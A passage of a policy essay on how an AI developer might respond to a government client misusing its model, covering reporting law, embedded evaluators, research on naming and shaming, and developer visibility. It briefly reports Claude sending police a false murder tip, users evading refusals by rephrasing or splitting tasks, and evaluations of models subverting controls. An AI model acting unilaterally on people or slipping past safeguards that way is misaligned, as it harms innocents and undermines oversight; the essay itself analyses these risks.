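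Other laws may help in some cases. California's general labour law protects workers who report violations of American law, but that is little use if the abuse breaks only another country's law. A federal trade secrets statute gives people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to an American official to report a suspected crime. Employees of US defence contractors have some protection when they tell Congress or an inspector general about lawbreaking connected with a contract. An employee would need a lawyer to work out which of these laws applied, and would have to find one without telling the employer.

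Even employees whose job is to talk to outsiders may be fired over it. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

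Outsiders can't tell which side is right, but either way, a cautious colleague would now want written permission before telling a monitor anything awkward. Microsoft's new internal channel for staff concerns avoids this danger, but it lets the company decide whether anyone outside finds out.

### How banks report their customers

US banks have had to report their own customers for decades. Under Bank Secrecy Act rules, a bank that suspects a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money must file a suspicious-activity report with the Treasury's financial crimes unit, usually within 30 days. The bank doesn't have to prove its suspicion, and the law shields it from civil liability for filing. It must not tell the customer about the report.

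Under a similar duty, the employee could report the requests without knowing whether anyone had been arrested. The ministry could hardly accuse the developer of disloyalty for obeying a law that also binds all the developer's rivals, and would find it harder to retaliate for a report it didn't know about.

The ban on warning the client is less attractive here because it would rule out asking the ministry for an explanation or objecting privately, which are the mildest responses and sometimes the most effective. It would also complicate suspension, because a ministry that suddenly loses its service may guess why. Investigators sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspicious account open so that they can watch it. If they asked a developer to keep its service running, complying would mean continuing to rank people for arrest. A workable rule would have to let the developer block the ministry's requests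 without telling it that a report had been filed.

The other difficulty is the volume of reports. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, partly because banks can be punished for missing a criminal but risk little by filing too often. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From suspicion to action* (2017) that only about a tenth of such reports in Europe led to further investigation. An AI regulator with a few dozen staff would do worse. A reporting duty limited to government clients and to things like arrest lists would produce fewer reports, so someone might be able to read them.

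### How lawyers leave noisily

Lawyers owe their clients secrecy, but American professional rules generally require a lawyer to withdraw if continuing would mean assisting a client's crime or fraud. Leaving quietly may not be enough, since other people may still rely on documents the lawyer prepared. The American Bar Association's guidance therefore allows the lawyer to announce the withdrawal and disown the documents without saying why, which lawyers call a noisy withdrawal. A lender who receives such a notice knows to look at the documents again, although the lawyer hasn't revealed what the client said.

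After the Enron scandal, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule for outside lawyers whose corporate clients ignored evidence of serious wrongdoing. In some cases, the lawyer would have had to quit and tell the Commission within one business day that the reason was "professional considerations". Many lawyers objected that the rule would destroy their clients' trust, and the Commission never adopted it.

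A developer could copy the method without waiting for a law. If it had assured a parliamentary committee that the ministry used its model only to translate documents, it could write to the committee that it had stopped serving the ministry and was withdrawing that assurance. The letter would not quote any requests or make any claim about arrests, but the committee would know what to ask the minister.

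The signal works for lawyers because they seldom disown their own documents for ordinary reasons. Technology suppliers, however, often drop clients over price or unpaid bills, so a regulator can learn almost nothing from a bare announcement that a contract has ended unless the developer has said beforehand what it would mean. The announcement can also be unfair to the client, which has no specific charge to answer.

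### Monitors outside and inside the company

A developer can take a finding to an outside monitor when no authority wants it. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) already periodically assesses its member companies. An independent assessor interviews staff and studies how the company handled particular government demands, such as an order to hand over a user's data. GNI's board, which includes civil society groups and investors as well as companies, then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow GNI's principles. The public gets a summary, but the assessor's full report stays confidential.

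GNI built this system mainly to deal with government demands on companies, and a ministry that buys a product poses a slightly different problem. Civil society experts at its 2026 session on government customers stressed that outsiders can't do their part unless a company's checks are meaningfully transparent. Secrecy law also limits what companies can tell even a trusted assessor. EFF left GNI in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, because it no longer believed that member companies were free to tell it what their government was making them do.

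The evaluators who started working inside AI companies in late 2026 have much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". Anthropic's stated reason is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. This reasoning resembles the case for telling a monitor about the ministry.

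It is doubtful that METR could report a client's misuse. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the evaluators' role as verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments" and reporting incidents. A usage policy is arguably a safety commitment, so an evaluator could check whether Anthropic enforces it against a government. But METR's expertise and published assessments concern the risks of the models themselves.

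Redaction is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can make METR remove information in certain narrow categories. One of these is customer data, according to Dmytro Sizov's 2026 report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The ministry's requests would surely count as customer data. METR may still describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they are justified. It could therefore tell the public that Anthropic had withheld something about a client without good reason, which would be similar to a noisy withdrawal.

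Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

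A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full text. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for Anthropic on 4 December. White called the material commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, under the same title, and requested a copy in confidence by 11 December. A developer that won't show a legislature sensitive evidence even in confidence can't easily claim that confidential reporting makes publicity unnecessary, though Anthropic may reasonably doubt that a committee of politicians can keep a secret.

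Gyges argues more bluntly that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic has since given up its veto over publication, which is a real concession, but the point still holds because Anthropic invited METR in and can end the arrangement. Its comparison with bank examiners is too generous, since a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR is examining misbehaviour during a large training run, Goodfire is studying the models' internal workings, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of these assignments covers what clients do with the models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;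 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the access much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

Suppose an OpenAI employee told an Apollo researcher about the arrest lists. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That right is useful for the subject Apollo came to study, but it's doubtful that it would help with anything else.

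Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a better safeguard, which is to give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information only in the published version. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. Executives protecting a profitable client could not keep a finding from the board, although the board might protect the client too.

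To handle client misuse, a monitor would need permission to read clients' requests, and clients would strongly object. Large companies including Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton have already demanded new guarantees or cut their use of some models for fear that developers will learn from their data, according to The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use*. A compromise would be to let the monitor see only the cases that the developer's staff have flagged. The monitor would miss any misuse the staff overlooked, but the developer would find it harder to conceal the flagged cases.

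### Reporting by the model itself

The model reads every request, so it could alert someone before any employee noticed. Anthropic and OpenAI both advise against this for now. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that unauthorised whistleblowing on severe misconduct might be justified in principle once a model has exhausted other options. But it tells Claude to basically rule this out, because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough and society has no system for handling such reports. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, its description of how models should behave, listed whistleblowing among the goals that a model must not adopt for itself. The October 2026 revision also supports caution, since it makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and keeps models subject to human oversight. This caution seems right. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude submitted a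 false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*. A model that wrongly reported a ministry could start a diplomatic row, and officials could try to trick it into reporting their rivals. The model can still refuse to rank the petitioners, and a developer can build a system that passes suspicious requests to its own staff.

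### When the client controls the authority

This approach is weakest where the abuser is the authority or appoints it. If the hypothetical ministry runs the police, reporting to them would reveal to the ministry what the developer knows and perhaps who found out. MSF learned when it complained about rapes in Darfur's prisons that reporting to an authority the abuser controls can be more dangerous than saying nothing.

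The EU AI Act requires member states to assign supervision of high-risk police AI systems to their data protection authorities or to bodies that meet similar standards of independence. This should help in a country with one bad ministry and otherwise honest institutions. It helps much less where the government has also replaced the regulators and judges.

The developer could instead go to its own government, which can protest diplomatically and restrict exports but can't order a foreign ministry to delete a list. Malaysia's 1MDB scandal, in which officials and their associates looted a state investment fund, is a hopeful precedent from banking. In 2015 Prime Minister Najib Razak replaced the attorney general during the investigation, and the new one cleared him. American, Swiss and Singaporean authorities kept investigating because the money had passed through their banks. A Malaysian court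 convicted Najib in 2020, but only after he had lost an election. The foreign authorities couldn't finish the case themselves, and they had a claim to jurisdiction that an arrest list might not give them. They may also be less willing to investigate an ally's police than to recover stolen money.

If the client is the developer's own government, the developer may have no friendlier government to turn to. California lets state officials pass incident reports to the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so a report about a federal agency could end up with that agency. Federal courts are more independent, but they can act only when someone brings a case. A petitioner who doesn't know about the list can't sue over it, and the developer may have suffered no injury of its own. The best remaining recipient may be an opposition politician on an oversight committee, though the finding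 could then reach the newspapers within a week.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has a sensible rule for this situation. It usually expects people to report to an authority before going public, but it still protects them if they go straight to the public with reasonable grounds to believe that the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer or involved in the breach. The directive protects individuals and leaves classified information to national law, so a developer can't rely on it but could adopt the same test. That test would let the developer in the invented case bypass the police at once, though it would still need a reason to bypass the data protection regulator.

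## Does public criticism change what governments do?

If the client controls both the police and the regulators, the developer may have nobody left to tell except the public. Whether that would help the petitioners depends partly on how governments respond to public criticism. For about twenty years, political scientists have used statistics to study whether governments behave better after outsiders publicly criticise their human rights abuses, a practice known as naming and shaming, but they haven't agreed on an answer. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming* reviewed research on mass atrocities and found mixed results on whether criticism helps and little evidence about what makes it effective.

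### How publicity could work

To change what a government does, public criticism has to reach people who can punish the government for abuse, such as its own citizens. Davis, Murdie and Steinmetz (2012) argue in *Makers and Shapers* that people under repressive governments need human rights groups to tell them about abuses. They think that without that information, people are no less likely to believe that their government respects human rights when abuse gets worse. People who know about the abuses can protest, or vote against the government if they have a vote.

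Foreign governments can also act against a criticised government. *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions* finds that repressive governments are more likely to face sanctions when international human rights groups are active against them. Murdie and Peksen (2014), in *The impact of human rights INGO shaming on humanitarian interventions*, find the same for military intervention in non-Western countries between 1990 and 2005. Donors can withhold aid, though how much a criticised government loses probably depends on its relations with the donor.

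Some governments care enough about their reputation to show restraint before anyone punishes them. In 1994 the Mexican army surrounded the Zapatistas, a small guerrilla group fighting for the political inclusion of indigenous people, and many observers expected a massacre. The government negotiated instead. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* attributes its restraint to the journalists and campaigners who were watching.

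### How it can backfire

People often resent foreigners who tell them what to do. According to a summary by the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, Jack Snyder argues that criticism from cultural outsiders can look like contempt for the whole society, and that local elites can exploit the resulting anger. Writing in Public Seminar, Rochelle Terman gives the example of a 2009 Ugandan bill against homosexuality, which included the death penalty in some versions. Western governments condemned the bill, and donors suspended aid. By her account, the pressure made the bill a symbol of national independence, and parliament eventually passed it unanimously, although the president had wanted a milder solution.

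A government can also hide the evidence by restricting the local groups that international critics depend on for information. *Silencing Their Critics* (Smidt, Perera and colleagues, 2020) describes how some governments do this.

A government can also respond to criticism by switching methods. When the UN Human Rights Council criticised one kind of physical abuse, that abuse tended to decrease while other kinds increased. An interior ministry that loses its AI rankings of petitioners could go back to using informers, or charge the same people with tax offences.

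### What happened in 145 countries

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008), the first global statistical study of the question, covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Hafner-Burton measured criticism by counting Amnesty International's press releases and reports, articles on human rights in Newsweek and The Economist, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. She measured repression a year later on two scales. A scale from 0 to 8 covered political terror, meaning killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and a scale from 0 to 6 covered political rights such as fair elections. She controlled for wealth, population, democracy, war, treaty membership and each government's earlier repression.

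Terror didn't fall after criticism, and it rose very slightly after criticism by Amnesty. By her estimate, a country with the highest number of Amnesty publications recorded in a year would score about a tenth of a point higher on the terror scale a year later than a country with none. When several kinds of critic targeted a country, torture and disappearances also tended to increase. Political rights tended to improve, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance in her basic model and somewhat clearer in other tests.

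Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for this combination. The first is that a leader can pass an election law more easily than he can control every prison guard. The second is that some leaders make a visible concession and use violence to cancel its effect. In the 1990s Nigeria's military ruler, Sani Abacha, held local elections while his government terrorised citizens to keep them away from the polls. The first explanation doesn't fit an interior minister who ordered the rankings himself, but the second might, because he could publish a code of AI ethics and keep using the rankings.

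The arrests in the invented case would count as political imprisonment, which is part of the terror scale. In one of Hafner-Burton's models, political imprisonment rises after criticism, but the evidence for that result is weak, and she advises caution about it.

### The selection problem

Critics don't choose their targets at random. If they mostly criticise the worst governments, criticism will correlate with abuse even where it reduces it.

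Suppose there are 20 governments. Without criticism, ten severe abusers would each torture 100 people next year, and ten milder ones would each torture 10. Critics target eight of the severe abusers and two of the milder ones, and each government they criticise tortures a fifth fewer people than it otherwise would.

| | Criticised | Not criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Severe abusers | 8 governments, 80 victims each | 2 governments, 100 victims each |
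| Mild abusers | 2 governments, 8 victims each | 8 governments, 10 victims each |
| Average victims per government | 65.6 | 28 |

Criticism spared 164 people from torture, but this benefit shows up only when researchers compare governments whose abuses are similarly severe. Without that adjustment, criticism appears to do harm, because the criticised governments torture more than twice as many people on average as the others.

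Hafner-Burton's study avoids this simple mistake by accounting for each government's past record. But critics may also react to signs that abuses are about to get worse. A government that tortured 100 people last year and has just arrested the opposition leader may be heading for 150. If criticism holds the number down to 120, the statistics will show a rise from 100 to 120 after the criticism.

Criticism can also look more effective than it is, because critics often speak after an exceptionally bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway. But if a government holds back because it fears publicity, as Mexico's may have done in 1994, critics have nothing to condemn, and the effect of that fear isn't counted.

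Amnesty didn't simply target the worst governments. Only three of the eleven countries with the worst terror scores in 2000 were among its ten main targets, which also included the United States and the United Kingdom. The selection problem is therefore probably smaller than in the example, at least for Amnesty, though the news magazines did write more about worse abusers.

Hafner-Burton also tried economists' standard remedy, which is to find something that affects how much criticism a country receives but has no other connection with its abuses. The researcher then uses only the variation in criticism that this factor explains. For terror, she used the size of the armed forces and the share of UN General Assembly votes that a country missed. She warns that these predicted criticism too weakly to settle the matter. A large army might also affect terror directly, which would make the test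 invalid. She accepts that criticised governments may have used less terror than they otherwise would have.

### Mass killing

The results are more encouraging for the worst crimes. In *J'Accuse!*, Krain (2012) studied genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents) that were under way between 1976 and 2008. He found that the killing became less severe after criticism by Amnesty, the Western media or the UN commission. Because he studied only killings already in progress, his work can't show whether criticism prevents them from starting.

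Broache and Cronin-Furman (2020) later separated the two kinds of killing and found that criticism helped only in politicides, according to Peace Science Digest's *Identifying the Most Effective Form of Intervention to Mitigate Mass Atrocities*. A single Amnesty report raised the chance that the killing would become less severe from 63% to 66.5%. That gain is worth the effort of a report, but the killing would probably have eased without one. The researchers suggest that killers may be more willing to compromise with political opponents than with an ethnic group, though they couldn't test this.

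Krain's and Hafner-Burton's findings may differ because a government committing mass killings has to worry about sanctions and foreign military intervention, while one that jails petitioners usually doesn't. If so, the results for mass killing give a developer little reason to expect that public criticism would restrain a client that makes arrest lists.

### Local groups and outside pressure

In *Shaming and Blaming*, Murdie and Davis asked what else criticism needs to work. They used a computer-coded record of who did what to whom in Reuters reports, such as Human Rights Watch demanding action from Macedonia on 1 November 2001. The record covers criticism by more than 400 human rights organisations. Their sample included about 130 countries between 1992 and 2004, with about 1,300 annual observations in total.

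Murdie and Davis found that criticism by human rights organisations alone didn't improve human rights. It helped where the country had many human rights organisations of its own, or where other governments, international bodies or individuals abroad were also putting pressure on the government. It helped most where both were true. In OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming*, they add that outside pressure mattered more than local organisations, and could work even in countries where human rights organisations had no presence.

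This fits what happened in Darfur, where access improved after UN officials and foreign governments took up the cause. But outsiders may join a campaign because they can see that a government is about to give way, in which case they have less influence than they appear to. The record also leaves out any criticism that Reuters didn't report.

Practitioners have a similar impression. In a survey reported in *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights* (Kinzelbach and Lehmann, 2015), staff of liberal political foundations and their local partners expected domestic criticism to have more effect if a European Union member state echoed it. Kinzelbach and Lehmann acknowledge that the survey wasn't representative.

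### Reprisals against people who complain

A country's average record can improve while the people who complained suffer reprisals. Steinert and Smidt (2025), in *The Backlash Against Civil Society Participation in International Organizations*, looked for such reprisals. Anyone can complain to the UN's human rights experts, who may then write to the government concerned. The UN publishes these letters, which name the people and organisations whose rights the government has allegedly violated, and organisations that complained on their behalf.

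Steinert and Smidt compared countries' treatment of civil society groups between 2011 and 2022 with the number of letters the UN had sent each government. Because the UN doesn't choose which governments to write to at random, they used turnover among the UN experts who send the letters. Newly appointed experts send fewer letters while they learn the job, regardless of what any particular country does. They estimated that each extra letter increased repression of civil society groups by 6.5% of a standard deviation, and reprisals against people who had cooperated with the UN by 24.3% of a standard deviation. The backlash occurred in both democracies and dictatorships.

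Turnover is a clever choice, but it is the same for every country in a given year. The comparison therefore depends on about a dozen years and could be misleading if repression happened to worsen worldwide in years when the experts were experienced.

The researchers also surveyed organisations named in letters to 15 governments. They contacted 485, and 66 took part. Many said their relations with the government had worsened after they complained, and very few reported an improvement. The statistical result was significant in the researchers' preferred model but not in all the others. In India, the researchers found more media reports of repression against organisations after the UN named them.

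Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, is more hopeful about a different UN procedure, in which committees rule on individual petitions. She argues that a ruling can improve human rights in a repressive country if local groups publicise it. Only people in countries that have accepted the procedure can use it, and some of the governments most likely to retaliate probably haven't accepted it.

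### Who does the criticising

Murdie and Davis counted outside pressure but did not consider the relationship between those applying it and the target government. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Terman argues that this relationship matters at least as much as what the critic says. She draws on data from many countries, survey experiments, and a detailed case study of criticism aimed at Iran.

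She argues that governments take criticism from an ally more seriously because they value the relationship and because the ally has something to lose by speaking. They can dismiss a rival's criticism as propaganda, and may even gain support at home by defying it. But rivals have the most reason to criticise and allies the least, so criticism is most common where it is least likely to help. Records of the UN's regular reviews of each country's human rights support part of her argument. Governments were more likely to accept a recommendation from a friendly state than a substantively identical one from another state. However, a government that accepts a recommendation may not act on it.

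Survey experiments avoid the selection problem by showing foreign criticism to a randomly chosen group of people and not to the others. Any difference between the groups' answers comes from the criticism or from chance. Terman told UChicago News, in *When does shaming work*, that international criticism made people more nationalistic and more hostile to human rights campaigning. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show that a minister will respond by arresting more people.

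The more recent *How does shaming human rights violators abroad shape attitudes at home* (2025) examines whether the reactions of their own citizens explain why governments keep criticising each other even when it backfires. Kim (2026), in *International and Domestic Determinants of Interstate Human Rights Shaming*, uses US State Department press statements and a survey experiment with 3,600 Americans to argue that principle matters in these decisions, as well as strategy and domestic politics. A government that criticises another to please its own citizens may be satisfied with a statement that does nothing for the victims. A developer whose staff are threatening to resign would face the same temptation.

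### Why quiet diplomacy is harder to study

Quiet diplomacy is harder to study than public criticism because researchers can't count conversations that both sides have promised to keep secret. If a minister quietly releases a prisoner after a private visit, neither he nor the visitor has much reason to say so, and the minister may have agreed only because nobody would find out. Failures usually come to light through leaks, and people leak when they are angry, so leaked cases probably make quiet diplomacy look worse than it is, while diplomats' own accounts make it look better. The ICRC's leaked report on Iraq is unusual in recording a success as well as a failure.

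Comparisons of private and public pressure have another selection problem. Organisations like the ICRC go public only after private talks have failed, so a lower success rate for publicity doesn't show that it is the weaker method. If private talks succeed with 60 governments out of 100, and the ICRC then denounces the other 40, of which ten improve, the success rate is 60% for private talks and 25% for publicity, even though publicity succeeded with ten governments that had ignored private talks.

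The same caution applies to the war in Bosnia. A 2015 summary on the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *name and shame campaign* page counts 13 occasions when the ICRC publicly voiced concern, usually after a massacre. Eleven of these statements were quite mild. The killing didn't decrease in the following weeks. This is discouraging, but a few mostly mild statements in one war are a poor test of forceful publicity, and the ICRC was addressing people who had probably already ignored its private appeals.

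Some research comes closer to measuring the effect of private pressure. In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley compared 16 countries over about three decades. They found that independent monitoring of places of detention was associated with less torture, but that safeguards in the first hours of custody, such as prompt access to a lawyer, mattered more. Many of these monitors publish reports, so the result is better evidence for visits than for secrecy.

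Better evidence is possible in principle. An organisation that visits prisons could record each private request and the response, and let researchers see the records after a few years. If it had too few staff to visit every prison at once, it could also visit them in random order and compare the prisons it had visited with those still waiting. A developer could do something similar more easily by logging each private objection, its date, and whether the client's requests changed afterwards.

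### What carries over to a developer

Nearly all this research concerns criticism by campaign groups, governments and UN bodies, and none of the studies above tested what happens when a company criticises its own client. The studies also measure a whole country's record over a year or more. The ministry could stop using the model without changing its country's score, or keep using it while the score improved for other reasons.

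Murdie and Davis's finding probably carries over best to AI developers, because there is no obvious reason it should depend on who speaks first. A developer's disclosure is more likely to help if lawyers, journalists or human rights groups in the country can use it, or if foreign governments will take it up. The developer can check some of this before publishing.

Terman's theory is harder to apply. A developer is closer to an ally than to a rival, since it loses money by speaking out and has to admit that its own product ranked the petitioners. People have good reason to believe an accusation that does the accuser so much harm. But an ally's criticism also works because the target wants to keep the relationship, and a ministry that can easily replace its supplier may not care. If the developer comes from a rival country, the ministry can call the disclosure a foreign attack, and many citizens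 may agree.

The risk that a government will switch to less visible abuse is greater with AI than with most of the abuses in these studies. The ministry could download a capable model and run it on its own computers, where no supplier would see the requests. Disclosure might still be right, but the developer shouldn't assume the rankings have stopped just because its own system no longer produces them.

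UN letters can expose people to reprisals by revealing to a government who has complained. Here, the ministry already knows the petitioners' names, because it supplied them, but it doesn't know who discovered the misuse. Disclosure may therefore newly endanger the employee who did, or a local colleague whom officials wrongly suspect.

Studies of criticism alone also can't show what a developer would achieve by making a public statement and cutting off the service at the same time. Publicity can influence suppliers as well as governments, as it may have influenced Microsoft in 2025. Even if criticism doesn't concern a ministry, it may concern the ministry's other suppliers.

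## How much can a developer see of a client's use?

A developer can act on misuse only if somebody finds it. The employee in the invented case found the arrest lists because the ministry sent its requests through a system that the developer's staff could read. If the ministry had bought the same model by another route, the employee might have seen only a bill, or nothing.

### Accounts, interfaces and promises to keep nothing

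Developers see most when someone types into a consumer account, because they hold the conversation and any documents the user pastes into it. Businesses and government departments more often connect their own software to a model through a commercial interface. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it, and the logs may include prompts, responses and the results of automatic checks. A month is enough time to investigate an unusual jump in traffic, but it is often too short for a complaint from outside, because a petitioner's lawyer may not learn how the police chose their targets until long after the arrest.

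Some business customers get a promise that the developer will keep nothing. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company discards prompts and responses after processing a request, and its staff can't review them. Automatic checks still run, but they have looked at each interaction separately. The ministry could pass them without lying, by making requests that each look like office work. It could ask the model to extract the names from a scanned petition, then to count each person's posts about the government, then to sort a table by the totals.

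Splitting up a task can defeat safeguards even when the developer keeps records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less effective when the user broke the work into smaller sessions.

OpenAI is testing a remedy called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company a narrowly defined warning, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The developer could learn from such a warning that something was wrong at the ministry, but not exactly what.

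Anthropic at first required customers who wanted its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days. It relaxed the rule less than three months later, after businesses objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* still gives 30 days as the normal requirement, with exceptions that the company must expressly authorise. Under its new system, Anthropic will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that they control. This is sensible for a hospital, but less reassuring when the customer is suspected of misuse, because a ministry that controls the storage may be able to withhold or delete the evidence.

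### Cloud hosts and resellers

A company that only rents out computers and storage usually promises not to look at what its customers put on them. It can still see which services a client buys, how much data the client stores and what technical help the client requests. Microsoft investigated a military client in 2025 without reading the client's content. Purchase, storage and support records might show that the ministry had suddenly started using a great deal of text analysis, but they wouldn't show whose names were in the text.

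Resale puts another company between the developer and the user. Claude reached classified American systems through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and through Palantir, which builds software for the military. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that this is how Claude came to be on the screens of officials monitoring the seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. People at Palantir told Albergotti that language models usually make up only 10% to 20% of a customised Palantir application. Even a developer that could read every request might therefore see only parts of an operation.

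A developer in this position has to ask its reseller how the client is using its model, and asking can harm the developer. A senior defence official told Albergotti that an Anthropic employee had discussed the Maduro raid with a Palantir executive, who took the conversation as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic called this account false and said it had discussed only routine technical matters. A federal court later found that the government's record didn't show whether the alleged questioning concerned Claude's abilities, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else.

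### What the court found about Claude Gov

The same court, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, has given the clearest public description of what a developer can see on a classified network. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in Anthropic's suit over its supply-chain-risk designation, compares Claude Gov with the commercial version of Claude. Claude Gov is a set of models for national security users, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025.

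Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic also can't read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court called this "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic couldn't enforce by technical means.

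Much of this evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it couldn't interfere with military systems. But the government didn't challenge the evidence, though it had strong reasons to.

Anthropic therefore fought to keep two rules even though it had no direct way to know whether the Pentagon obeyed them. The rules still had some value, because a contractual ban gives an official grounds to refuse an order and gives a whistleblower a specific violation to report. But Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only through a leak, if at all.

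Anthropic's lack of access also helped its case. The Pentagon had warned in a memorandum that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and the evidence that it couldn't do so undermined that claim. A developer that demands to see classified work, or to be able to stop it, makes such suspicions more plausible.

### What developers have published

Developers have exposed state-linked misuse on systems whose use they can monitor. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI later linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked the model to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

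OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the progress report and found it on several websites, next to memes attacking Takaichi. Most of the accounts posting them were created in late October. The user had also described spreading a false rumour that the dissident Jie Lijian was dead, and Voice of America had reported such a rumour in 2023. OpenAI did not name the person. It could not match many of the other tactics to anything visible online, and people reporting progress to their superiors have reason to exaggerate.

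Two cases Anthropic published in September 2026 are closer to the invented ministry's case. In China, Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the authorities' term for suppressing unrest. The user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning, close monitoring and interception before they could submit petitions. Anthropic linked this work to a police academy student. It linked related operations to a city's cyber police and a local state security bureau.

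The other case concerned Mali's state intelligence service, which Anthropic named. A single subscriber, probably a consultant in the capital, used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The user had the warrant requirement removed from the part of the platform that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic could see this because the engineering happened in its own system. It couldn't see whom the agency was watching, because the finished platform ran on local computers with other models. For the same reason, banning the subscriber ended the development work but not the surveillance. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said that other users had also moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards or bans became too much trouble.

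Published cases are a tiny and unusual sample. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Anthropic says it publishes the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts just over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024.

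### Why paying governments are missing

Neither company appears to have published a comparable report about a government using its models under a negotiated contract. The surveillance cases in Anthropic's report involve subscribers, contractors and clusters of accounts. Among large technology companies, Microsoft's action against an Israeli military unit comes closest to an exception, and EFF points out that Microsoft investigated only because of a public leak.

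Limited visibility is a good explanation for the silence about Claude Gov, since Anthropic can't report prompts it never sees, but it doesn't explain the silence about government clients on commercial systems. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Nobody suggested that the agency had done anything wrong, but the refusals show that a government body can be subject to the same automatic checks as a business. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI have found no violations by such clients or have found some and dealt with them privately.

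Legal secrecy rules that protect some clients explain part of the difference, and contracts explain another part. By January 2026 the Pentagon's contract terms allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, so the Pentagon could do some kinds of work that would get an ordinary user banned.

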